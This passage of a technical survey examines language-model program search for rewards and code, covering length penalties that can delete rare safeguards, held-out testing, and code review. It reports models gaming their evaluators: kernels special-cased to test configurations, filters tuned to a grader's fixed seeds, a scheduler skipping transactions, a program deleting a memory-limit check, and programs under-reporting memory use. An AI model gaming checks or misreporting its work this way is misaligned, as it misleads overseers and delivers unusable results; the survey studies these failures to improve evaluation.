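The three programs from the ant section have lengths 10, 20 and 30 and fitnesses 1, 1 and 2. The covariance of length and fitness is 3.33 and the variance of length is (100 + 0 + 100)/3 = 66.7, so c is 3.33/66.7 = 0.05. The penalised fitnesses are 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, 1 − 1 = 0 and 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Fitness-proportional selection therefore picks the shortest and longest programs half the time each and never the middle one. The expected length is 5 + 15 = 20, the same as the current mean. Without the penalty, it would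 rise to 22.5.

The search recalculates c in each generation, so the penalty can shrink as the differences in fitness shrink. In Poli and McPhee's experiments, recalculating c this way tightly controlled average program size under various conditions.

This c is the slope of the straight line that best predicts fitness from length. The method therefore penalises each extra unit of length by the fitness gain the line predicts for it, whether or not the extra code causes that gain. In the example, the longest program is twice as fit as the shortest but has no better chance of becoming a parent. If shorter programs tend to be fitter, c is negative and the method rewards length, which stops the average length from falling.

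The calculation also assumes that variation leaves length unchanged on average. If a language model added four nodes to every program it rewrote, a c of 0.05 would let the mean length rise from 20 to 24 nodes. The penalty c would have to be higher to offset these additions, which a search could estimate by comparing parents with their children. But with only eight or 16 rewards in a round, one lucky training run could change the estimated slope considerably.

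### Sorting rewards by size

LIMEN takes program size into account without penalising it. Jaswal and colleagues store each interface (a reward and its observation code) in a grid. One axis groups interfaces by the number of features the agent observes, in ranges such as 1 to 50 and 51 to 100, and the other groups them by the number of nodes in the reward's syntax tree, also in ranges. An interface competes for a place only with others in the same cell.

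A short reward therefore can't displace a long one from a different cell, even when their fitness is nearly equal. Under a length penalty, the two would compete directly and the longer one would start at a disadvantage. The grid is meant to maintain variety and does nothing to lower the average length.

Fitness still affects which interfaces the model revises. The search draws the parent interface from the whole archive 70% of the time, with probability proportional to fitness. Otherwise it draws at random from one of several separate subpopulations. A run tests only 30 interfaces, which typically fill 15 to 20 cells. The prompt includes an instruction to simplify only if the parent succeeds more than 90% of the time.

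The printed rewards differ greatly in length. A reward for a robot arm that follows a moving target has four terms, while one for a four-legged robot that must stay standing when pushed has 14, including penalties for tilting, falling and high torque. The lack of a length penalty evidently didn't make every reward grow, but one example from each task can't show whether the longer reward is bloated.

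In the pushing task, the robot receives a shove of 150 to 400 newtons every 75 steps, about six times in a full episode. The reward's penalties for tilting and falling probably apply often during training, and a reward without them might well score lower. Selection may therefore favour programs that keep these terms, but it doesn't favour keeping the button program's force penalty.

The grid wouldn't reliably preserve that penalty either. If the cells were 50 nodes wide, adding a 12-node term would move a reward to the next cell only about a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, the versions with and without the term would compete for the same cell, and chance differences in fitness would probably determine which one was kept.

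### The price of a rarely used safeguard

The main hazard of penalising length in reward programs is that it can delete such safeguards. Suppose the force penalty is 12 tokens long and, in one episode per 1,000, prevents an accident that would lower fitness by 1. Its average benefit is 0.001 per episode. If the length penalty subtracts 0.001 per token, including the force penalty lowers the program's score by 0.012. The program therefore scores 0.011 higher without it, and selection favours deleting it.

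The force penalty would offset its length penalty only if it prevented an accident in 1.2% of episodes, or if an accident deducted 12 points. An accident that injures someone should arguably deduct more than a missed press. If it deducted 100 points, the force penalty's average benefit would be 0.1, well above the length penalty.

However, a search doesn't measure this average. If it tests each policy in 100 episodes, there is a 90% chance that the dangerous situation never comes up. The program with the safeguard then has no advantage in fitness, however bad the accident would have been, and it is 12 tokens longer. If the two versions tie, lexicographic selection removes the safeguard, even though this method has no coefficient to get wrong. The rule in *LLM-Meta-SR* would be especially severe, because the two versions are nearly identical and the shorter one dominates.

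Removing the length penalty would not make the safeguard's benefit easier to detect. At a success rate of about 90%, each program would need about 720,000 test episodes for a difference of 0.001 to equal two standard errors. Without the penalty, the safeguard would survive or disappear largely by chance, whereas the penalty consistently favours deleting it.

These numbers are invented, and no experiment found so far shows a length penalty removing a safeguard from an evolved reward. The closest case is a fault in Omni, the best operator from *LLM-Meta-SR*. With a population of 100 formulas, Omni cuts the start of the training data into 25 slices of at least seven cases and also draws 25 random subsets. For each slice or subset, it picks the formula with the lowest error, or the smaller formula if two tie.

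With 80 training cases, 13 of the 25 slices are empty. Omni gives every formula an infinite error on an empty slice, so all the formulas tie and the smallest one wins regardless of how well it fits the data. The smallest data set in the search had 192 training cases, enough to fill all 25 slices, so the fault could not affect any operator's score. Zhang and colleagues found it by reading the code. They added a line that discards empty slices and replaced those slices with extra random subsets. The repaired operator did better on small data sets.

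They attribute the fault to the narrow range of data sets, not to the length limit. There is no record of whether the model ever wrote a version with the missing check. If it had, that version would have scored about the same on the search's data sets but been slightly longer, so the survival rule would have counted against it.

Length pressure doesn't remove every unused safeguard. Another printed operator has a two-line fallback in case the main loop finds no first parents. With 100 formulas this can't happen, because the first pass always finds one. The two operators that the model combined to make this one both had the same fallback, and the model kept it.

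That persistence suggests a difference from classical GP. Crossover removes branches at random, so a long run will eventually produce a version without the safeguard. With a language model, selection can favour the shorter version only if the model writes it, and the model may keep such checks because similar code usually includes them or because the code's purpose is clear. A reward term named `excessive_force_penalty` might therefore be safer than the same formula without a name. This is a guess from one example, and a strict line limit could still lead a model to drop the term.

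### Shortening rewards without losing safeguards

One remedy is to put the safeguards outside the code that the search can change. An engineer would write the force penalty once, the system would add it to every evolved reward, and its tokens would not count towards length:

```
def reward(state, action):
    r = clip(evolved(state, action), -10, 10)
    if state.force > 50:
        r -= 100
    return r
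```

Without the clip, the search could cancel the penalty by making the other rewards much larger. With these limits, the evolved part can differ by at most 20 between any two actions at a given step, so it can't outweigh the penalty of 100 in a single step. It could still do so over more than five steps if pressing too hard led to higher rewards afterwards. This kind of protection also covers only the dangers the engineer thought of.

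Another approach is to shorten the code only in ways that provably leave its output unchanged. A simplifier could delete a line after `return`, merge two identical penalties, or reduce the 22 operations of the PixelCopter reward to two. It would keep the force penalty, because that term changes the output for some inputs. It could remove the button program's clip on distance only if its input included the fact that the hand can never be two metres from the button.

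This method is safe but may not keep programs short. Soule, Foster and Dickinson (1996), in *Code Growth in Genetic Programming*, compared removing non-functional code with penalising longer programs, and only the length penalty effectively limited size. When they removed the non-functional code, the programs grew mainly by adding code that could have had an effect but never ran. The force penalty is this kind of code. A simplifier that keeps every useful safeguard must also keep useless conditions that no scenario has triggered. This may be acceptable in a reward search of five rounds, since such conditions have little time to accumulate.

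A search could also delay its length penalty, which should reduce the risk that short, useless programs take over before any good ones exist. Omni does something similar with formulas. When it chooses second parents, its weight on complexity rises from 0.25 to 0.5 over the run. (The prompt had included requests for both simple formulas and a selection pressure that changed over time.) Omni's formulas were more accurate than those from nine kinds of hand-designed operator, and smaller than those from some of the best of the nine.

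For rare safeguards, though, a late penalty may be no better than an early one. By then most of the surviving rewards train policies that succeed about equally often, so selection can come down to length. Luke and Panait identified the same problem with fixed penalties.

Leaving length out of the search and shortening only the winning reward would be safer. An engineer could delete one term at a time, retrain the policy and decide whether the term was worth keeping. With three training runs per deletion, a 14-term reward would take 42 runs, slightly more than an entire search in the BIRD study. Simplifying the code first would reduce that number. The engineer could also skip safeguards like the force penalty, whose value the test can't measure.

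## Held-out scenarios: the GPU kernel searches

A held-out scenario, which plays no part in selection or feedback, can sometimes measure a safeguard that the search's own scenarios never trigger. It can also expose programs that do well only on the cases used to select them. Changing the cases between generations, as Gonçalves did, is different because every case still affects selection. The most detailed study of held-out tests in language-model search covers GPU programs, not reward programs.

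### Sixteen failures among 53 wins

In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had the language models Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 speed up GPU kernels, which are small programs that a graphics processor runs on many threads at once. Ten of the 22 tasks were scientific computations from Gallego's earlier benchmark, *Metal-Sci* (2026), and the other 12 came from cryptography.

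Each search kept one program at a time. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, the model received the current program and its timings and wrote a revision, which replaced the current program only if it scored higher. The score combined the program's speed on three configurations of the task, such as three input sizes, and was zero if any output was wrong. After the last round, Gallego ran the final program once on a held-out configuration. The descriptions of the cryptographic tasks required programs to work for any configuration, and no prompt encouraged the models to game the score.

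In 53 of the 65 searches, the final program was at least 5% faster than the starting program on the search configurations. For 16 of these programs (30%), the improvement did not carry over to the held-out configuration. Two gave wrong results there, ten ran slower than the starting program, and four ran at about the same speed.

| Cause | Programs | Example | Speed-up in the search | Speed-up on the held-out case |
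|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected branch | 9 | Opus, sum of products | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| Error in untested code | 2 | Opus, random sampling | 10.6× | Wrong results |
| Assumption about the data | 3 | Gemini, adding points in buckets | 6.87× | 1.02× |
| No room for improvement | 2 | Gemini, number transform | 1.40× | 1.01× |
| Branch for a disclosed test | 4 (passed) | GPT-5.5, lattice encryption | 3.92× | 4.08× |

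The two programs had no room for improvement on the held-out configuration because the starting program already ran about as fast as the hardware allowed, so this result doesn't indicate a flaw in either of them.

### Four ways to fit the test

The most common fault was a neglected branch. One cryptographic task multiplies d tables of numbers together and adds up the products. All three search configurations had d = 2, and Opus wrote a program with this structure (the listings here are simplified):

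```
if (d == 2) {
    // optimised by hand: three multiplications per pair
} else {
    // general loop, which the search never timed
}
```

The held-out configuration had d = 3, so the program used the slow loop. The task description forbade building d into the program as a constant. The program satisfied this rule by reading d from memory, but then checked whether d was 2. In its explanation, Opus called d = 2 "the benchmark case".

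Gallego puts one program without any such branch in the same group, so a scan of the code for suspicious conditions would not flag it. Opus had rewritten a shared subroutine to use a small lookup table. This worked well in the search configurations, which used the subroutine three times per thread. The held-out configuration used it 15 times, which exhausted the processor's fast memory and cut the speed to a third of the starting program's.

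Other programs contained errors in code that the search never ran. In a task that draws random samples in D dimensions, the search used 8, 16 and 32 dimensions:

```
if (D == 8)       sample<8>();
else if (D == 16) sample<16>();
else              sample<32>();   // 24 dimensions also end up here
```

The held-out test had 24 dimensions, but the program treated them as 32. In another task, Gemini made a subtler mistake: it wrote a constant of about nine billion that was off by 5, in a branch that only the held-out test used. GPT-5.5 wrote the same branch with the right constant. In the search, Gemini's program was 36.5 times faster than the starting program and GPT-5.5's was 46 times faster, so the search scores did not show that only GPT-5.5's program worked.

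Three of the cryptographic task descriptions disclosed the held-out configuration by mistake. For example, the description of a task from lattice encryption said that the modulus q would be 3329 or 8380417. The search used only 3329, but GPT-5.5 wrote a separate version for each:

```
if (q == 3329)         { /* version for the search cases */ }
else if (q == 8380417) { /* version for the held-out case */ }
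```

Four winners had a branch for a disclosed test. All four passed, so Gallego does not count them among the 16 failures. Adding these four and removing the two harmless failures gives 18 of the 53 wins (34%) that were fitted to the tests in some way.

The last type of fault is an assumption about the data. One task sorts points into buckets and adds up the points in each. Gemini's program gave each bucket to a single thread:

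```
for (point in my_bucket)      // about one point, if evenly spread
    total = add(total, point);
```

This is fast when the points are spread evenly, as they were in the search. In the held-out data, about 38% of the points fell into one bucket, so one thread had to add them one after another while the rest waited. The reward x − 1 has a similar fault, because it works only if the button is at the hand's starting height, and it has no branch that would reveal this.

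The 30% figure is a rough estimate, since Gallego ran only one search for each combination of task and model, on one type of chip. A language model classified the failures and Gallego reviewed the results. A second language model, which did not see the first classification, agreed on 15 of 21 programs. Gallego also repeated three of Opus's searches. In the sum-of-products task, the new winner had no branch for d = 2 but was again about 11% slower than the starting program on the held-out test, because Opus had optimised the arithmetic for only one of two number systems. The win with the lookup table did not recur.

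### Hiding the held-out case

To test whether the disclosures caused the special-casing, Gallego ran new searches on the three affected tasks. Each model worked on each task twice, once with the original description and once with the held-out configuration removed from it. With the original descriptions, four of the nine winners had a branch for the held-out case. Without the disclosure, none of those four model-task pairs produced such a branch.

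One new branch appeared in a task about chains of hashes, where GPT-5.5 wrote special versions for several output widths, including the held-out 32 bytes. That width is part of a published standard, so the model could guess it. GPT-5.5 had optimised every width, and its program ran 20.8 times faster than the starting program on the held-out test. Listing the possible cases is therefore harmless if the program handles all of them well.

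Hiding the held-out test barely changed how many winners passed it (seven of nine when the description disclosed the test and eight of nine when it did not). The clearest effect was in lattice encryption, where GPT-5.5's held-out speed-up fell from 2.31 with the disclosure to 0.68 without it. Gallego concludes that the disclosure had hidden a failure to generalise. That is plausible, but each condition had only one search, and the other two models showed the opposite pattern on the same task, failing the held-out test when it was disclosed and passing when it was not.

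### What ten bits of feedback can certify

Gallego also proves a limit on how far feedback can inflate a score. Suppose scores lie in a range of width B, and the search tests its programs on N cases drawn at random from all the cases that matter. Let Ĵ be a program's average score on those N cases and J its average over all cases. If the search receives k bits of feedback in total, then with probability at least 1 − β every program it tests satisfies

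$$J \ge \hat J - r, \qquad r = B\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, such as whether the new program beat the old one.

The proof counts the programs that the search could have tested. The language model's random choices are fixed in advance, so only the feedback can change what it writes, and the first program is determined before any feedback arrives. After one bit of feedback there are two possible second programs, after two bits there are four possible third programs, and so on. Ten rounds could lead to 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 programs, plus the one the search started from. In general there are at most 2^(k+1) programs.

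This list does not depend on which test cases come up, so we can treat each program on it as if we had chosen it before drawing the cases. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a given program's measured average exceeds its true average by more than r is at most exp(−2Nr²/B²). The probability that this happens to at least one program on the list is at most 2^(k+1) times that bound. Setting the product equal to β and solving for r gives the formula.

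Gallego's example has ten rounds with one bit each, three test cases and a β of 0.05:

$$r = B\sqrt{\frac{11 \times 0.693 + 3.00}{6}} \approx 1.33\,B$$

The true score can't be more than B below the measured one anyway, so the bound certifies nothing. Reducing r to a tenth of the score range would take 10.62/0.02, or about 530 cases. Much of the problem is the small number of cases, since even a single program chosen in advance would need about 150. The kernel searches also returned exact timings instead of one bit per round. Gallego counts these as 1,920 bits over ten rounds, which raises the requirement to about 67,000 cases.

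This is a worst-case guarantee, and a score can be accurate with far fewer cases. But programs that recognise their test cases can produce about this much inflation. Suppose there are 12 equally common kinds of case and a program can tell them apart. The search pairs up the kinds and, for each pair, tries a program that does better on one kind and worse by the same amount on the other. One comparison shows which kind is more common in the sample, and the search keeps the version that does better on that kind. The gains and losses cancel over all cases, so the true score doesn't change. In Gallego's simulation with 48 cases, six such comparisons raised the measured score by 14% of the range.

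The attack works only when there are few enough cases to list. Lattice encryption has only a few standard moduli, so a program can have a branch for each. If the test draws an input size from 100,000 possible values, a handful of branches will almost never match. Gallego proves that the gain from branching on individual cases shrinks towards zero as the most likely case becomes rarer. Two kernels written by GPT-5.5 had special versions for grid widths such as 256, 1,024 and 2,048, and failed at 192 and 1,536, which are not powers of two.

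Testing a wide range of cases doesn't protect against assumptions about the data, such as evenly filled buckets, because these assumptions aren't tied to a named case. The test also has to change the data's distribution and measure what the search was meant to improve. All nine programs with neglected branches gave correct results on the held-out configuration, so they would have passed a test of correctness alone.

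### Private contest tests

The contest programs in EvoTrace provide a second check, because AtCoder, which runs the contests, has private tests that the searches never used. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 combinations of framework and problem on these tests, comparing the starting program with the one that had the best public score. They write that two of the four frameworks overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning that the private result got worse although the public score improved. However, their table shows three frameworks above 30%: EvoX (3 of 8 problems), OpenEvolve (3 of 9) and ShinkaEvolve (2 of 6). GEPA overfitted on 1 of 7.

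Across all 30 combinations, private performance improved in nine, worsened in nine and stayed the same in 12. Six of the nine losses were at most 69 rating points and could easily be noise. The other three were 489, 1,610 and 1,995 points. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the private tests while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610, although both had improved their public scores.

### Searches that can read the evaluator

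A search can overfit more easily if it can read the test cases. In *Where Autonomy Belongs*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this on a task where programs remove noise from signals. The usual evaluator has five fixed signals, each of a different type. The team ran three search systems with the evaluator's code visible and again with it hidden, three times each. They scored the final programs on two sets of new signals. One set had 25 signals of the same five types, and the other had 20 signals of ten types, with different kinds of noise and different settings. The table averages the three systems, with differences calculated before rounding.

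| Test signals | Evaluator visible | Evaluator hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original five | 0.795 | 0.702 | 0.093 |
| 25 new signals, same types | 0.750 | 0.698 | 0.052 |
| 20 new signals, wider range of types | 0.712 | 0.704 | 0.009 |

More than half of the advantage remained on new signals of the same types, but almost none remained on the wider set. Testing on new cases from the same generator therefore showed only part of the overfitting.

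One program from a search with a visible evaluator shows how this happened. It sorted each signal into one of the five types and applied a filter tuned for that type. According to a comment in the code, the filters were tuned "against the grader's fixed seeds". The program scored 0.809 on the original signals, 0.784 on new signals of the same types and 0.688 on the wider set.

With one of the three systems, programs written with access to the evaluator were still better by 0.066 on the wider set, perhaps because the code also showed how the scoring worked. With the other two systems, access made programs slightly worse, by 0.020 each. These are averages of three runs, so the small losses may be noise. Access changed scores by less than 1% on the task of packing 26 circles into a square, which has only one case and so no other cases to generalise to.

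If the environment code in Eureka's prompt lists the scenarios for a later test, the test is no longer held out. An engineer can keep the list in a separate file, but the prompt must still include enough of the environment code to show which inputs a reward can use.

### A scheduler that skipped 99 transactions

Held-out cases don't help when the scoring rule is flawed. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, studied searches for programs that order database transactions so that they all finish quickly. Each of three workloads had 100 transactions, and the score was a million divided by one more than the total running time. The evaluator checked the schedule for repeated or invalid entries, but not for missing transactions.

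The highest-scoring program scheduled one transaction per workload and skipped the other 99. Its total running time was 46, and it scored 21,277. The best program that scheduled every transaction took 227 and scored 4,386. Another search method produced a program that skipped transactions less obviously. It dropped about 45 from one workload, completed the other two, and scored 4,973, which looked like an ordinary improvement.

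Counting the scheduled transactions would have caught the fault immediately. New workloads would not have revealed it, because each evaluation already included a randomly drawn workload and a program can skip 99 transactions on any workload.

Longer experiments made the exploit more likely to appear. Only 2 of the 40 searches with that method found the extreme version, so a study with one search would have had a 5% chance of finding it, and one with three searches about a 15% chance. Oved and colleagues see this as a reason to run more searches, because the exploit revealed a fault in the benchmark. Finding faults this way requires someone to inspect the winning program. If a search automatically returned its highest-scoring program, running it longer would make a useless result more likely.

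### Testing a reward on new scenarios

A new environment can test either a trained policy or the reward program used to train it. If an engineer moves the button up the wall, an arm trained only with the button in its old place might still reach there, even if its reward uses the button's position. That failure would make a sound reward look bad. To test the reward itself, the engineer has to train a new arm with the button in its new place.

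Published evaluations often test only the policy. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) reports scores on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. Rewarding agents with an average of several terms, instead of for success alone, raised their score from 76.6 to 88.1 at the easiest test level, but only from 29.7 to 30.5 on two types of task left out of training. To find out whether the reward itself suits those two types, someone would have to use it to train agents on them.

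The learning algorithm and its settings should vary too, because a reward can overfit to them, as in Hungry-Thirsty. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) retested each final reward by training an agent from scratch five times, which helps separate a good reward from a lucky training run. But every run used the same algorithm, A2C, with the same settings, so the test could not detect a reward that works only with that setup.

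Detecting faults like the scheduler's requires a different measure of success. For example, the arm that punches the button would pass at every button position and with every learning algorithm unless the test also measured force.

Another option is to test the reward without training a policy. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) compares how a learned reward and a trusted one rank a varied set of recorded behaviours. For the button task, the set could include a gentle press, a punch and a hundred steps of hovering. The button program ranks hovering above an immediate press, so the comparison would expose this exploit even if no policy had found it. But the trusted ranking has to be right. If it ignores force, it will rank the punch as highly as the gentle press.

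A full test of one reward, with five runs for each combination of three environments and two learning algorithms, takes 30 training runs, compared with 40 for an entire search in the BIRD study. Most teams could run a full test only on the winning reward. If that reward fails and the engineer returns the results to the search, those scenarios become part of the feedback, and the next winner must be tested on new ones.

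Testing a trained policy takes far less computation than training it, but random tests are still a poor way to find rare faults. If a fault appears in 1% of scenarios, 100 random tests will miss it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Reducing that probability to 5% takes about 300 tests, or about 3,000 if the fault appears in one scenario in 1,000. An engineer would learn more about whether an arm needs the force penalty from a few tests with a deliberately jammed button.

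## Code review: what readers and automatic checks catch

A reader can find the button program's force penalty in seconds, even if no test has triggered it. It is harder to judge from the code what a trained arm will do. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, broke that judgement into eight checks and applied them to human-written rewards for self-driving cars. They surveyed 19 papers and examined ten of them closely, often asking the researchers for details the papers left out.

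| Check | What a reader looks for | Failures in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to do the task, with no guarantee that they are harmless | 13 of 19 used shaping |
| 2. Wrong preferences | A worse outcome that earns more than a better one | 7 of 9 |
| 3. Wrong attitude to risk | A gamble that the reward favours and people would refuse | 9 of 9 |
| 4. Loopholes | Bad behaviour that policies learn because the reward encourages it | No blatant cases |
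| 5. Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but don't affect the reward | Not counted |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | Not counted |
| 7. Trial and error | Tuning the reward until the agent does well | 8 of 8 |
| 8. Incomplete description | No mention of the discount factor, time step or end of an episode | 9 of 10 |

The totals differ because Knox and colleagues could estimate returns for only nine of the ten rewards, and only eight teams explained how they had designed theirs. A reward that fails any of the first four checks is faulty, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

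For the second check, they compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine rewards gave the car that crashed a higher return.

The third check is to calculate how often a car can crash before it would score higher by staying parked. Suppose a reward gives 20 for completing a 10 km trip, 0 for staying parked and −100 for a crash halfway. Five completed trips make up for one crash, so the car scores higher by driving as long as it covers more than 55 km per crash. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old would still have scored higher by driving than by staying parked. The estimate for drunk teenagers is rough, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game. A heavy penalty can teach an unskilled car never to move, so Knox and colleagues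 suggest starting with a light one and raising it as the driving improves.

Nearly all evolved rewards would fail two of the checks, because reward search is automated trial and error and most of the programs it produces contain some shaping. Failing those checks therefore reveals little about a particular program. The fifth check, which is to look for outcomes the reward ignores, is more useful. A reader who applied it to the humanoid benchmark's reward might have noticed that none of the terms depended on which way the robot faced.

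### Two checks on the button program

Suppose the arm's hand starts 30 cm from the button, an episode lasts 100 steps, and the hand can press the button on the fifth step. Without discounting, the button program gives a total reward of 9.8 for a gentle press, 43.5 for hovering 4 cm away, −30 for staying at the start and −90.2 for pressing too hard. It fails the second check because hovering earns more than pressing gently.

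The third check reveals a fault that is harder to see. The `r -= 100` penalty discourages excessive force less than a reader would probably expect. An arm that presses gently 60% of the time and too hard 40% of the time earns about −30 on average, the same as an arm that never moves. In an episode of 400 steps, staying still would earn −120, so even an arm that always pressed too hard would do better. The reward program doesn't specify the length of an episode.

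Both checks take only a little arithmetic, but someone must first think to check for hovering or a hard press. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can't realistically check by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour in a domain as complex as driving. It calls for automatic validation and suggests starting with software that generates critical traffic scenarios.

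### What reading catches in evolved code

A simple text search can find some exploits. Gallego recommends searching GPU kernels for branches that test configuration values. Before the held-out test, this search would have flagged every winner with an explicit special case. It would also have flagged harmless code, such as a hashing program with a separate, equally well-tuned branch for each of three input sizes.

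The same search would have missed two of the worst failures, the slowdown caused by a lookup table and the constant that was off by 5. In ten rounds, the model's written reasoning never mentioned the setting in which the lookup table failed, and a reader would have had to recalculate the constant to find the mistake. A text search would probably work less well on reward programs, which are full of ordinary conditions such as `if pressed`.

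Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, used language-model search on ten problems in computer systems. One was to place AI models on graphics processors with limited memory. A program deleted the variable that held the memory limit, which made the limit check raise an error, and then caught the error and carried on. The effect is like that of this invented sketch:

```
try:
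    fits = memory_used <= MEMORY_LIMIT   # this name no longer exists
except NameError:
    fits = True
```

Programmers routinely write code to catch errors, so someone reading only the finished program could easily mistake this for a precaution. In another task, a program meant to send data to several cloud regions cut costs by 90% by not sending some of the data. A third program balanced the load between the parts of a model by giving 97% of them a weight of zero. These two problems might be easier to spot for a reader who knew the task, and would be easier to detect with a test that counted what the program had delivered.

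*VULCAN* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2027) found a similar exploit in evolved rules for deciding which items to remove from a full cache. Several programs, including the best one, reported using 16 bytes of bookkeeping per item when they used up to 40. The simulator relied on the reported figure, so it let them store more items than the cache could hold, which raised their scores. In a separate experiment, a coding agent wrote ten programs, and four of them changed counters they were only supposed to read. Another contained a memory error that no test triggered.

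Dwivedula and colleagues consider manual review impractical at this scale. They have the model write in a language without pointers, recursion or unbounded loops, which guarantees that every program finishes and handles memory safely. A search can give reward programs similar protection by passing them a copy of the state, so they can't alter the simulator. But such a language can't rule out hovering, because the button program already satisfies its restrictions.

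Reward searches are also small enough for people to review. The bookkeeping exploit came from a search of 50 programs, and most searches in the BIRD study covered 40. An engineer could read all 40 in a day or two, and the winning program in much less time.

### Language models as reviewers

Larger searches often use a language model to review programs. In *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard*, Brown, He and colleagues (2025) searched for bijections, which are rules that pair every object in one set with exactly one object in another. Ordinary tests checked each program's pairing on small sets. A language model then scored the program on whether it cheated, whether it matched its own description and how simple it was.

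When the same model scored the same program repeatedly, its scores spanned the whole range. A search that selects on such scores will often keep a program because it happened to get a high one. Useless programs survived when the team gave the scores little weight, and random variation in the scores interfered with the search when it gave them a lot. Brown and colleagues suggest using models to reject cheating programs and ranking the rest by other measures.

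A filter works best on cheats that someone has already described. Some programs listed every object in both sets and paired them by position, which passes the tests but gives a mathematician no insight. The team stopped this by telling the writing model not to do it and the reviewing model to look for it. A later program instead found a partner for each object by brute-force search and got a nearly perfect score. Brown and colleagues conclude that an expert still has to inspect the leading programs occasionally.

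Running a filter several times can catch more exploits, but it also rejects more good programs. Suppose a model misses a certain exploit 20% of the time and wrongly flags 10% of sound programs. If the search rejects anything flagged at least once in three attempts, the exploit gets through only 0.8% of the time, but the search also loses 27% of its sound programs. These figures assume that the errors are independent, but a model that can't identify why a program rewards hovering will probably miss the exploit all three times.

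Model reviewers may do better when they have test results. Gallego's two model auditors received every version of a program along with its measured speeds, including those on the held-out configuration. They had to cite specific code and numbers for each verdict, and in 18 of 21 cases they agreed on whether a program was fitted to the tests or harmless. Having the held-out results made their task easier than finding an exploit in advance.

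### Predicting behaviour from a reward

There seems to be no controlled study of how often reviewers, human or model, find exploits in evolved reward code. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence. In that study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for the Hungry-Thirsty task. From the reward functions alone, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, and six of the 11 did no better than guessing. One participant complained about having to "just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". The researchers deliberately included misleading rewards, so people may do better on ordinary ones. But these rewards were far shorter than most evolved programs, which may be harder to judge.

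The same participants were right 93% of the time when they also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient of each reward. To calculate it, someone first ranks a set of recorded behaviours from best to worst. The coefficient then measures how well the reward's returns agree with that ranking:

$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs of recordings that have the same order in the person's ranking and under the reward, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X₀ counts the pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ those tied only in the person's ranking. The result runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Potential-based shaping doesn't affect the result if all the recordings start from the same state.

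Suppose a person ranks the four button recordings in the order gentle press, hovering, staying still, hard press. The button program reverses the first two and agrees on the other five pairs, so its coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Without the hovering recording, its coefficient would be 1. With 12 recordings there would be 66 pairs, and a single reversal would give a coefficient of 0.97, even if that reversal made hovering the best policy. The reversed pairs are therefore worth checking as well as the coefficient. Most participants (73%) preferred a version of the tool that also plotted the two rankings side by side.

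The study probably overstates how much the coefficient helps in practice, because the "expert" ranking came from the task's fitness measure, which the researchers also used to decide which reward was better. A real expert might rank some recordings wrongly.

Ranking recordings also takes time, although in Hungry-Thirsty 12 recordings gave coefficients close to those from 1,200. The Gran Turismo filter of Ma and colleagues used a version of the same coefficient and needed about 100 pairwise judgements. Once someone has ranked the recordings, scoring another reward takes almost no computation.

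*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the coefficient helps people write a reward. Eleven practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All saw the returns for pairs of recorded landings, and six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The average and standard error for the group of five are what you would get if one reward always worked and the other four never did, so one more working reward in that group would have closed much of the gap. The task also remained laborious. Participants made an average of 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without it.

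### Removing one term at a time

Reviewers can use the same recordings to find out what each part of a reward does, without training any policies. They delete one part, recalculate the returns and check whether their order has changed.

| Version of the button program | Gentle press | Hovering | Staying still | Hard press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 9.8 | 43.5 | −30 | −90.2 |
| Without the clip | 9.8 | 43.5 | −30 | −90.2 |
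| Without the bonus for being near | 9.3 | −4.5 | −30 | −90.7 |
| Without the force penalty | 9.8 | 43.5 | −30 | 9.8 |

Deleting the bonus makes the gentle press score highest, which identifies the bonus as the cause of the hovering exploit. Deleting the force penalty makes a hard press score as well as a gentle one, so the penalty clearly matters even though it is never triggered in training. Seeing this requires a recording of a hard press, which an engineer might have to stage.

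Recalculated returns can't show whether a term helps the arm learn. Without the distance term, the four recordings would stay in the same order, but an untrained arm would get no guidance until it came within 5 cm of the button. Testing whether a term helps learning requires retraining, with several runs per term.

Removing terms one at a time can also make a duplicated term look useless. *PROF*'s walker reward penalised almost every bad posture twice, so deleting either penalty would leave the other in place. An engineer who saw little change from each deletion and then deleted both penalties would remove the protection. The sixth check, for redundant attributes, would warn of the duplication.

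### Reviewing only the changes

Reading the changes between two versions takes less time than reading a whole program, and it reveals deletions that can't be seen in the finished code. The missing memory limit would have appeared as a deleted line. In a five-round reward search, a reviewer who followed the best program would have at most four sets of changes to read.

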